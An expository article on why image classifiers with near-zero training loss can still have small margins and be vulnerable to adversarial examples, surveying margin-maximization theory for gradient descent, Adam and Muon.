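# The "illusion of convergence": classifiers with near-zero training loss that remain non-robust

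## What do loss, margin and robustness each measure?

The "illusion of convergence" is a stage of training at which a classifier's loss is almost zero but some of its weights are still far from their final values. The phrase comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024), which uses it to help explain why an image classifier that labels nearly every photograph correctly will often change its answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. The paper argues that this happens partly because training usually ends too soon, when the loss appears to have converged.

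Judging that account requires distinguishing three quantities. The loss is the number that training reduces, the margin is a distance, and robustness is the classifier's success rate under attack. A classifier can do well on one of these and very badly on another, so one can't be inferred from another.

### Scores and losses

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 brightness values. A neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class from this list and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

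Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit a set of labelled examples. Clean training uses the examples unaltered, whereas adversarial training first alters them with an attack. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered examples that the network classifies correctly, is the obvious measure of success, but gradient descent cannot optimize it directly because a slight change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same. Gradient descent instead minimizes a smooth substitute, the loss, by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

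For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With only two classes, one can write the label y as +1 or −1 and use a single score f(x) whose sign is the answer. Cross-entropy then reduces to the logistic loss:

ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) is the lead of the correct class over the wrong one. It is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when the correct answer is more decisive. The logistic loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) at a lead of 0, 0.0067 at a lead of 5, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a lead of 20, but it does not reach exactly zero at any finite lead.

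Every misclassified example contributes at least ln 2 to the loss, so if the loss summed over the training set is below ln 2, every training example is classified correctly. Further decreases in the loss are much less informative. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) uses the ln 2 threshold as the point from which its theorems apply.

A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x, can lower its training loss without changing any of its answers. The training data are linearly separable if some weight vector w classifies every example correctly, giving each a positive lead. Multiplying such a w by ten multiplies every lead by ten and lowers the loss, but changes no answer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the logistic loss on separable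 data therefore has no minimum at any finite w. Gradient descent pushes the loss towards zero by letting the weights grow without limit, while the predictions depend only on the weights' direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the weight vector in late training as growing steadily longer while its direction slowly rotates.

### Two kinds of margin

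The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The input margin of an example is the distance from it to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point in the same way, as the length of the smallest change that alters the label. For a linear classifier, this distance is exactly |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Multiplying f by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the distance stays the same.

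Deep networks have no such formula. The DeepFool algorithm approximates the network as linear at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the resulting change is an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label, because a shorter one may exist.

Much of the theory concerns a different quantity, the parameter margin. This is the smallest lead on the training set, rescaled so that scaling up all the weights does not increase it. Lyu and Li define it for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. The parameter margin is the smallest lead divided by the L-th power of the length of the weight vector. A network with ReLU units (which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero) and no bias terms is homogeneous, with L equal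 to its number of layers.

For a linear classifier without an intercept, L is 1 and the parameter margin equals the smallest input margin on the training set. For a deep network, Lyu and Li note that dividing the parameter margin by a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the output can change as the input moves, gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The true distance may be far larger than this bound, so either can rise without the other.

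The maximum-margin classifier is the one in a given family whose smallest margin over the training examples is largest. For linear classifiers, this is the hard-margin support vector machine, which minimizes ‖w‖₂ while requiring every lead to be at least 1. When the smallest lead is 1, the nearest example lies 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so minimizing ‖w‖₂ maximizes that distance. For neural networks, one must specify which margin is meant, and most theorems about training concern the parameter margin.

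### A tiny loss beside a small margin

A classifier can have near-zero loss and a small margin, even with only two training points. Suppose one point is at (0.1, 1) with label +1, the other is at (−0.1, −1) with label −1, and a linear classifier has weights (200, 0). Each point has a lead of 200 × 0.1 = 20, so clean accuracy is 100% and the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per point, which would appear as 0.0000 in a training log with four decimals. But the second coordinate has no effect on the classifier's output, so the boundary is the vertical line through the origin, only 0.1 away from each point.

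The weights (0.1, 1) give a much better boundary. It is the best line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two points. The points are 2.01 apart, so each is about 1.005 from the line.

| Weights | Lead | Logistic loss per point | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 0) | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
| (400, 0) | 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.005 |

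Doubling the weights from (200, 0) to (400, 0) divides the loss by about half a billion but does not move the boundary. The classifier with the widest possible margin has by far the highest loss of the three, only because its weights are small.

The same gap exists in networks. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) contrasts the input margin, which is the distance from an example to the decision boundary, with the output margin, which is a difference between logits. It observes that the standard hinge loss, a relative of the logistic loss, acts only on the output margin. Such a loss does not penalize a small distance to the boundary as long as the logits on the training examples are right.

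The example is static and doesn't describe training. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would never arrive at (200, 0) here. Each point multiplied by its label gives the same vector, (0.1, 1), so the first step would already go in the best direction. If the weights began at (200, 0), they would hardly move. One step with a learning rate of 1 would add about four billionths to the second weight. Whether training brings real classifiers to a position like this is an empirical question.

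### Attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker may make a change of size at most ε, commonly measured by either the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. An ℓ∞ limit allows the attacker to alter every pixel at once, provided that none changes by more than ε.

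*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction hurts most, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For the same ε and m, the score therefore moves further when the image has more pixels. In one of the paper's experiments, a logistic regression was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the attacked ones at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person can still read digits with changes of that size.

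For networks, the standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) promoted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker holds the weights fixed and treats the input as the thing to adjust. In the ℓ∞ version, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the loss.
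2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.

Attackers often repeat the whole procedure from several random starting points within the limit and keep the worst result.

When PGD attacks the two-point classifier with weights (200, 0) under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, it moves the point (0.1, 1) to (−0.05, 1). The score drops from 20 to −10, and the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 99.995%. The attack also makes it misclassify the other point. With weights (0.1, 1), no change within that limit alters the predicted label of either point.

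Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack of size at most ε. In principle, it equals the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and whose input margin, the distance to the boundary in the chosen norm, exceeds ε. It therefore depends on the whole distribution of margins, whereas the maximum-margin classifier is defined by the single closest example. Researchers normally measure robust accuracy on test images, while the margin theorems describe the training set.

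A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The robust accuracy is for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, usually uses this limit or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for the same images. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values in an image has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

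In practice nobody can check every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper describing their leaderboard, that exact robust accuracy is generally intractable to compute. Experiments instead report the share of examples on which a particular attack failed, which is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An attack with a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a classifier look more robust than it is, so the leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, instead of PGD alone.

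### What the phrase means, and what it claims

Haldar and colleagues use the term "illusion of convergence" for cases where the loss has nearly converged but the classifier has not. They split the input into directions in which the data vary a lot, which they call on-manifold, and directions in which the data vary little, which they call off-manifold. Suppose the two classes overlap slightly in the high-variance directions, so that a perfect classifier also needs the low-variance ones. The weights on the high-variance directions settle quickly, and they are enough to make the loss small. The weights on the low-variance directions converge more slowly, at a rate that the theorems tie to the ratio of the variances.

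In their proofs, Haldar and colleagues confine the weights to a bounded region so that the loss has a minimum at finite weights. The "final values" are the weights at that minimum, and they measure convergence as closeness to it. To argue that this minimum is also a robust, large-margin classifier, they rely on earlier work on the implicit bias of training, which is its tendency to favour one solution among the many that fit the data. The two-point example shows the symptom they describe but has a different mechanism, since its first coordinate separates the classes without any overlap.

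The "illusion of convergence" account makes three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. One is that when the loss is already close to zero, the margin is still well below the value it would eventually reach. This claim is only about optimisation, so one can test it by tracking margins through a long training run, without using adversarial attacks.

The "illusion of convergence" explanation also includes the causal claim that the shortfall makes the classifier fragile. This is harder to establish because fragility has other possible explanations. Even the widest attainable margin might be smaller than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute fragility to small changes adding up across many dimensions, which longer training does not obviously prevent. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. For the CIFAR-10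 network above, they estimate that this region extends over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so any image lies close to every class. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that finishes training along the lagging directions, leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, and checks whether robustness rises.

The remaining claim is that more clean training would make these classifiers robust. In the journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), Haldar and colleagues report that robustness improves markedly with extended training, or with second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the loss. This would solve the problem only if training could converge in a feasible time and the resulting classifier were robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably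 Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that for certain two-layer networks and datasets, training converges to a non-robust network even though a robust network exists that fits the same data. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a rise during a long run can mean that the boundary has moved away from the data or that the attack has stopped working.

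## Why does the loss vanish long before the margin is largest?

For a linear classifier on separable data, the margin provably lags behind the loss. After t steps of gradient descent, the loss is of order 1/t, while the weight vector's direction can still differ from the maximum-margin direction by an amount of order 1/ln t. Both rates follow from the exponential tail of the logistic loss, and a single training point is enough to derive them.

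### Weights that grow for ever

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Soudry and colleagues prove that, with a small enough fixed step size, the loss goes to zero while the length of the weight vector goes to infinity.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows how fast the weights grow. The only training point is (1, 0), with label +1, and the weights start at (0, c) for some positive c. The first weight, u, is also the point's lead, because w·x = u. The second weight stays at c because the point's second coordinate is zero. The best direction is (1, 0), so gradient descent can approach it only by making u large compared with c.

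Once u is more than a few units, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−u), and so is the size of its gradient. With step size η, each step therefore changes u like this:

u → u + η·e^(−u)

The larger the lead, the smaller the next step. Treating the steps as continuous time gives du/dt = η·e^(−u), or e^u du = η dt, and integrating both sides gives e^u ≈ ηt. So u ≈ ln(ηt), the loss is about 1/(ηt), and the error in direction, measured as c/u, is about c/ln(ηt). With η = 1 and c = 10, the numbers are:

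| Steps | Lead u | Loss | c/u | Angle from best direction | Margin (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.9 | 10⁻³ | 1.45 | 55° | 0.57 |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.72 | 36° | 0.81 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.36 | 20° | 0.94 |

Between 10⁶ and 10¹² steps, the loss falls by a factor of a million, while the directional error only halves. Halving it again would take a total of 10²⁴ steps, because each halving requires squaring the number of steps. At a million steps a second, 10¹² steps take about twelve days and 10²⁴ take more than 30 billion years.

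### The general theorem

Soudry and colleagues prove the same behaviour for every linearly separable dataset. Their theorem covers linear classifiers without an intercept. The loss must be smooth and decrease towards zero with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and the step size must be fixed and below a threshold that depends on the loss and the data. The starting weights can be anything. Then

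w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine and ρ(t) is a remainder. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, and in the degenerate exceptions it grows no faster than ln ln t. Since the first term grows and the remainder hardly does, the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ, with an error of order 1/ln t in the typical case. The shortfall in the margin is at most of order 1/ln t as well.

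The support vector machine solution arises because of how the gradient weights the examples. Late in training, an example with lead z contributes in proportion to e^(−z), so an example whose lead is 10 units larger than another's contributes about 1/22,000 as much. Only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still affect w noticeably. Apart from the remainder, w becomes a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This is the KKT condition for the hard-margin problem, and satisfying it guarantees the optimum because the problem is convex.

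In the one-point example, the remainder comes from a bad start, but it can also arise when the weights start at zero. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (Wang, Min and Wu, 2023) shows this with three training points. After each is multiplied by its label, two are at (γ, s) and one is at (γ, −s), where s = √(1−γ²). The best direction is the first axis, which gives the maximum margin, γ. Two points pull the second weight up and one pulls it down. The weight settles at s·w₂ = (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, where the single point's larger loss balances the pull of the other two. It then stays there while the first weight grows like ln t.

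Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the directional error of gradient descent from zero is exactly of order 1/ln t, so a better analysis could not improve the rate. The main conditions are that the support vectors span the data and that their plain average does not point in the maximum-margin direction with the right length. The pair of points (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1) fails the second condition, so the slow rate does not apply to it.

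The margin can converge slowly and still be close to its maximum. For the three-point dataset with γ = 0.1 and η = 1, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of 0.096 after a million steps, which is 96% of the maximum, and 98.5% after 10¹² steps. The one-point example with c = 10 reaches only 81% in a million steps. This difference comes entirely from the size of the remainder relative to ŵ, which depends on the data and the starting weights. So the first part of the "illusion of convergence" is possible under the theorem, but we have to measure a particular classifier to know how much margin it is missing.

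### Why the usual signs of convergence mislead

For the logistic loss on separable data, a small gradient does not show that the optimiser has finished, though people commonly read it that way. The gradient is a sum of examples weighted by roughly e^(−lead), so making any separating weight vector long enough brings the gradient, along with the loss, below any threshold. In the table above, the gradient is about 10⁻⁶ after a million steps, but the weights are still 36° off.

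Dividing the gradient by the loss removes this effect of scale. For the exponential loss e^(−u), the analysis in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) implies that the length of the quotient is at least the maximum margin. The maximum margin therefore lies between the classifier's current margin and this length, and if the two are close, the classifier is near the optimum. This check doesn't require knowing the maximum-margin classifier, but it applies only to linear models.

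The loss on held-out validation data can also mislead, because it can rise while the classifier improves. Suppose the maximum-margin classifier gets one validation example wrong. As the weights grow, that example's lead becomes more and more negative, and its loss grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. These figures are consistent with a slowly growing margin, but they concern clean accuracy and don't measure the margin itself.

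### Exponentially many steps, or polynomially many

Charles and colleagues built the one-point example to show how long clean training can take to reach a given margin α. The margin is u/√(u² + c²), so reaching α requires u ≥ αc/√(1−α²). Since u is at most ln(t + 1), the number of steps must satisfy

t + 1 ≥ exp(αc/√(1−α²))

With c = 10, a margin of 0.9 takes at least 900 million steps and a margin of 0.99 at least 3 × 10³⁰. The paper states a stronger bound, exp(c/(1−α)), but the last inequality in its proof is reversed, and the bound is false. For c = 1 and α = 0.5, it would require at least eight steps, but gradient descent reaches a margin of 0.66 in two. The corrected bound is still exponential in c.

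Adversarial training avoids the problem by changing what a small loss means. At each step Charles and colleagues shift every training point by a distance α in the direction that hurts most, then take a gradient step on the shifted points. For a linear classifier the worst shift lowers the lead by exactly α‖w‖, so the loss on an example becomes

ln(1 + exp(−lead + α‖w‖))

Lengthening the weights now lowers the loss only for examples that are already more than α from the boundary, and raises it for any closer example. An average of this robust loss below (ln 2)/n over n examples therefore guarantees that every example is at least α from the boundary.

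If α is below the maximum margin γ, the paper proves that the robust loss falls at a rate of about (ln t)²/t. The classifier then reaches margin α in a polynomial number of steps, roughly n/(γ−α)² raised to any power greater than 1. This speed depends on the gradient steps as well as the altered examples. If the learner instead picks an arbitrary separator of all the original and altered points in each round, it needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension in the worst case.

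The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the polynomial one assumes that training starts from zero and the exponential one assumes that it starts from (0, c). On the one-point dataset, clean gradient descent from zero would reach the maximum margin in one step. The paper's experiments are fairer, because both methods start from the same point and each has its own tuned step size. On two clusters of points in the plane, and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, clean training generally took much longer than adversarial training to reach a given margin. Adversarial training reached margin α quickly, but then it also slowed down.

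### What makes the margin grow faster

In clean training, the bottleneck is the factor e^(−u) in each step. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that changing the loss does not remove it. Within the family of losses it analyses, an exponential tail gives the best rate at a fixed step size, and that rate is still only 1/ln t. Losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin classifier.

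Dividing each gradient by the current loss works much better. The factor e^(−u) cancels, so u grows by a constant η per step and the lead increases like t instead of ln t. In the one-point example with c = 10 and η = 1, the angle falls below 1° after about 573 steps, whereas ordinary gradient descent would need about 10²⁴⁹. Nacson and colleagues prove a rate of (ln t)/√t for a version with gradually shrinking steps, and later work improved this to 1/t with constant steps.

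Ji and colleagues go further by looking at the weights that the gradient puts on the training examples. The scaled gradient is a weighted average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, and the shortest such average points exactly along the maximum-margin direction. Scaled gradient descent therefore, in effect, searches for the weights that give the shortest average. They speed up this search with Nesterov acceleration, a standard form of momentum, and translate the result back into an update for the classifier. The margin's shortfall then shrinks at a rate of about 1/t².

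Wang and colleagues found that scaled gradient descent is still slow on their three-point dataset because the second weight sits near its balance point, where the gradient hardly pulls it towards the best direction. The weight vector moves outwards parallel to the first axis, and its angle to the best direction shrinks only because the vector gets longer. Their remedy, progressive norm rescaling, occasionally multiplies all the weights by a constant greater than 1. This changes neither the direction nor the margin, but pushes the second weight beyond its balance point, so the next scaled steps pull it back in. Each cycle multiplies the vector's length while the sideways part stays about the same size, so the angle shrinks exponentially.

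| Method | Proved rate for the margin's shortfall |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | 1/ln t |
| Steps scaled by the loss, gradually shrinking | (ln t)/√t |
| Steps scaled by the loss, constant | 1/t |
| Dual acceleration | (ln t)/t² |
| Progressive norm rescaling | exponential in t |

On images of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues' method increased the margin faster than ordinary or scaled gradient descent, even though the proof requires the support vectors to span the data and here they did not. The method used tuned settings that grew more slowly than those in the theorem. Ji and colleagues found that the batch perceptron, a simple method that maximizes the hard margin directly, beat the earlier gradient-based methods on MNIST zeros and ones. Someone who only wants a large-margin linear classifier therefore doesn't need to train one with the logistic loss.

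These methods show that the lag comes from the optimiser, not the data. It is less clear whether they carry over to networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) prove the same 1/ln t rate for a two-neuron network in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, and warn that such enlarged steps can overshoot and permanently switch off ReLU units. Haldar and colleagues speed up training with second-order methods instead.

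### Large steps shrink the loss, not the angle

Recent theory has shown that very large constant steps can make the loss fall far faster than 1/t. The loss oscillates at first because each step overshoots, then declines steadily. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, show that for n examples in d dimensions, the worst-case length of the oscillation grows like (ln η)^(min(n, d) − 2), where η is the step size, so even an enormous step size adds relatively few steps. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a step size of 1/ε reduces the loss to order ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). With step sizes that adapt during training, *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) obtains an arbitrarily small loss within 1/γ²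 steps.

All of these guarantees concern the loss, and a tiny loss is easy to reach once the classifier separates the data. Suppose the data are the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (−2, −2) with label −1. Starting from zero, the first gradient step on the average loss gives weights of η·(0.75, 0.5). The loss is then about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with η = 20 and about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ with η = 200. In both cases the weights point 34° away from the best direction, and the margin is 0.83 out of a possible 1. With η = 200 the next step would move the weights by less than 10⁻⁶², which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away, leaving the weights unchanged.

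The known rate for the margin is 1/ln t for both large constant steps and small steps, according to the review of this work in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025).

### Adam and Muon maximize different margins

The Euclidean margin discussed so far is the one that gradient descent maximizes. Other optimizers use different norms of the weight vector and so tend toward different boundaries. The margin in a given norm is the smallest lead divided by that norm of the weights. For a linear classifier, this is the distance from the data to the boundary, measured in the dual norm. Dividing by the largest absolute weight (the ℓ∞ norm) gives the distance in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the inputs, while dividing by the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) gives the distance in the ℓ∞ norm.

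Adam, a widely used deep-learning optimiser, divides each weight's recent average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so every weight moves by a similar amount per step, however small the gradient has become. Fan and colleagues prove that, with suitably decaying step sizes, Adam on the full training set maximizes the margin in the ℓ∞ norm of the weights. After t steps, the shortfall from the maximum margin shrinks like 1/t^(1/3), much faster than 1/ln t. Their proof omits the stability constant, a small number normally added to avoid dividing by zero. In their experiments with the constant included, Adam first favoured the ℓ∞ margin, then drifted towards the Euclidean one once the gradients had become small relative to the constant. Fan and colleagues expect that, with the tiny constants used in practice, this drift would appear only after unrealistically long training.

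Batch size can also affect which maximum-margin classifier an optimizer converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier when it processes one example at a time, but to the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier when it uses the full batch. Stochastic gradient descent keeps its Euclidean bias at any batch size. Signum, which uses only the signs of an averaged gradient, keeps its ℓ∞ bias when its momentum is close enough to 1.

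Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices, now common in training language models. In its ideal form, it keeps each gradient matrix's singular vectors and sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. Fan and colleagues show that this kind of update, without momentum, leads to the maximum margin in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends both biases to smooth homogeneous networks, but proves only convergence towards KKT points.

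Practical Muon approximates the ideal update with a fixed number of polynomial iterations and adds a small constant when normalizing the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these changes make Muon converge to the same classifier as gradient descent, instead of the ideal update's limit. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the normalization stops having any effect and each update becomes proportional to the gradient. From then on, Muon stays within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run, so it has the same logarithmic growth.

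This theorem requires a step size far smaller than those normally used. For the logistic loss without momentum, the step size can be at most four times the constant, divided by a factor that is at least 485 for Muon's default polynomial and five iterations. With the default constant of 10⁻⁷ and data of unit length, the step size must be less than a billionth. Wu and colleagues also show that letting the number of iterations grow logarithmically during training can restore the spectral bias.

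| Optimiser on a linear classifier | Norm of the weights | Norm in which it maximizes distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent | Euclidean (ℓ2) | ℓ2 |
| Full-batch Adam without the stability constant | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | ℓ1 |
| Ideal Muon | Largest singular value | Sum of singular values, for matrix inputs |
| Practical Muon, in the limit | Euclidean | ℓ2 |
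| Coordinate descent with small steps | Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | ℓ∞ |

The last column affects how to interpret robustness tests that bound the attack in ℓ∞ norm. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and is the principle behind AdaBoost, converges to the linear classifier with the largest ℓ∞ distance to its nearest training example. Adam's "ℓ∞ margin" refers to the norm of the weights, and the classifier it converges to is best suited to attacks bounded in ℓ1 norm. Therefore, even when run to full convergence, Adam and gradient descent generally would not reach the linear classifier with the largest margin against ℓ∞ attacks, which researchers use most often.

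## Does the margin converge as slowly in neural networks?

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the margin of a two-neuron ReLU network converges at the same 1/ln t rate as that of a linear classifier. The proof is solid, but the margin's shortfall in that model is usually small, so it explains less about adversarial examples than you would expect from the rate. For larger networks, theorems describe the kind of solution that training approaches but not how long training takes to approach it.

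### What training converges to

The main theorem covers homogeneous networks, where scaling all the weights by c scales the output by c^L, so only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. Bias terms usually break this property. In a two-layer network, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies a signal that passes through both layers by c², but multiplies the second layer's bias only by c. Skip connections break homogeneity in the same way, because they carry a signal around a layer.

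Lyu and Li study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee a correct answer on every example. From then on the loss tends to zero, the length of the weight vector θ tends to infinity, and its direction approaches the KKT points of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

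The best solution is the network with the largest parameter margin. A KKT point must satisfy the constraints, and its weights must be a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples' leads. The coefficients in this sum can't be negative, and they must be zero for any example whose lead exceeds 1. Unlike in a linear classifier, a KKT point need not be the best solution, and Lyu and Li note that cases where gradient descent doesn't reach the largest margin are easy to construct. Some KKT points are also far from robust.

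Lyu and Li's proof tracks a smoothed version of the parameter margin, which for the exponential loss is ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L. They show that this quantity never decreases and that any change in the weights' direction raises it. Since the parameter margin is bounded above, the direction can't keep changing at the same pace forever. Whenever the direction nearly stops changing, relative to the growth of the weights, the network is close to a KKT point.

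This left open whether the direction converges or keeps drifting among several KKT points. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) ruled this out for networks built from standard layers in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, by proving that the direction traces a path of finite length. So every training example's lead, divided by ‖θ‖^L, also converges.

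Later work brought the theorem closer to practice. Lyu and Li's version for gradient descent with discrete steps requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extends the result to ReLU networks and to stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, assuming the parameter margin stays above some positive value. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds nearly homogeneous networks, including those with skip connections. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) covers other kinds of steepest descent, such as coordinate descent, which maximize margins in other norms.

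### Why the theorem gives no time limit

Ji and Telgarsky bound how much further the direction of the weights can move by a function of the gap between the smoothed margin and its limit. They prove that such a function exists but don't find it, and the limit is unknown during training, so their argument doesn't give the number of steps needed for convergence.

Lyu and Li do have a finite-time version, but it measures progress by the logarithm of the weight vector's length. Guaranteeing a point that satisfies the KKT conditions to within ε may require this logarithm to rise by order 1/ε². The length grows only like (ln t)^(1/L), so its logarithm grows like (ln ln t)/L, and the time bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε². If we set the unknown constant to 1, the bound for a two-layer network with ε = 0.5 exceeds 10¹²⁹⁴. This is only an upper bound, so real training may be far quicker.

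Ji and Telgarsky's experiments don't show how fast the margin converges either. They tracked the margins of all the CIFAR training images in two networks, a homogeneous version of AlexNet and a standard DenseNet, and the curves level off in both. But they plotted the curves against ln(n/loss), where n is the number of examples, to remove the effect of the step size. If the loss after t steps is roughly proportional to 1/t, moving a fixed distance along that axis multiplies the number of steps by roughly the same factor each time. A margin that levels off on such a plot could therefore still be converging very slowly in steps.

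Lyu and Li prove exact rates only for the loss and the weights. The loss is of order 1/(t·(ln t)^(2−2/L)), and since the leads scale with ‖θ‖^L, they grow like ln t regardless of depth. Cai and colleagues obtain the same rates for nearly homogeneous networks. But slowly growing weights do not by themselves make the margin converge slowly, because a network's biases could in principle move the boundary to the right place while the weights are still small. Proving that the margin lags requires tracking the boundary itself.

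### Two neurons and two training points

Smorodinsky and colleagues do this for the network

f(x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the two weights and two biases. There are two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1, and the loss is the average exponential loss:

½e^(f(−1)) + ½e^(−f(1))

The best boundary is the midpoint, 0, which gives an input margin of 1. The network has biases, but it is still homogeneous, with L = 1, because training changes only one layer.

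The model also has no inferior KKT points. Apart from scale, its only KKT point is (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (½, ½, −½, ½), where f(x) = x between the two training points. Gradient flow therefore converges to the largest possible input margin, and Smorodinsky and colleagues show that gradient descent with finite steps does too.

Once the loss is below ½, the network classifies both points correctly, so the first neuron must be active (have positive output) at +1 and the second must be active at −1. Either neuron may also be active at the other point, where it moves the score towards the wrong class. Gradient descent reduces that unwanted output to zero in a finite number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this specialisation.

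After specialisation, each neuron responds to only one training point. With step size η, the updates are:

w₁ → w₁ + ½η·e^(−(w₁+b₁))

b₁ → b₁ + ½η·e^(−(w₁+b₁))

w₂ → w₂ − ½η·e^(−(b₂−w₂))

b₂ → b₂ + ½η·e^(−(b₂−w₂))

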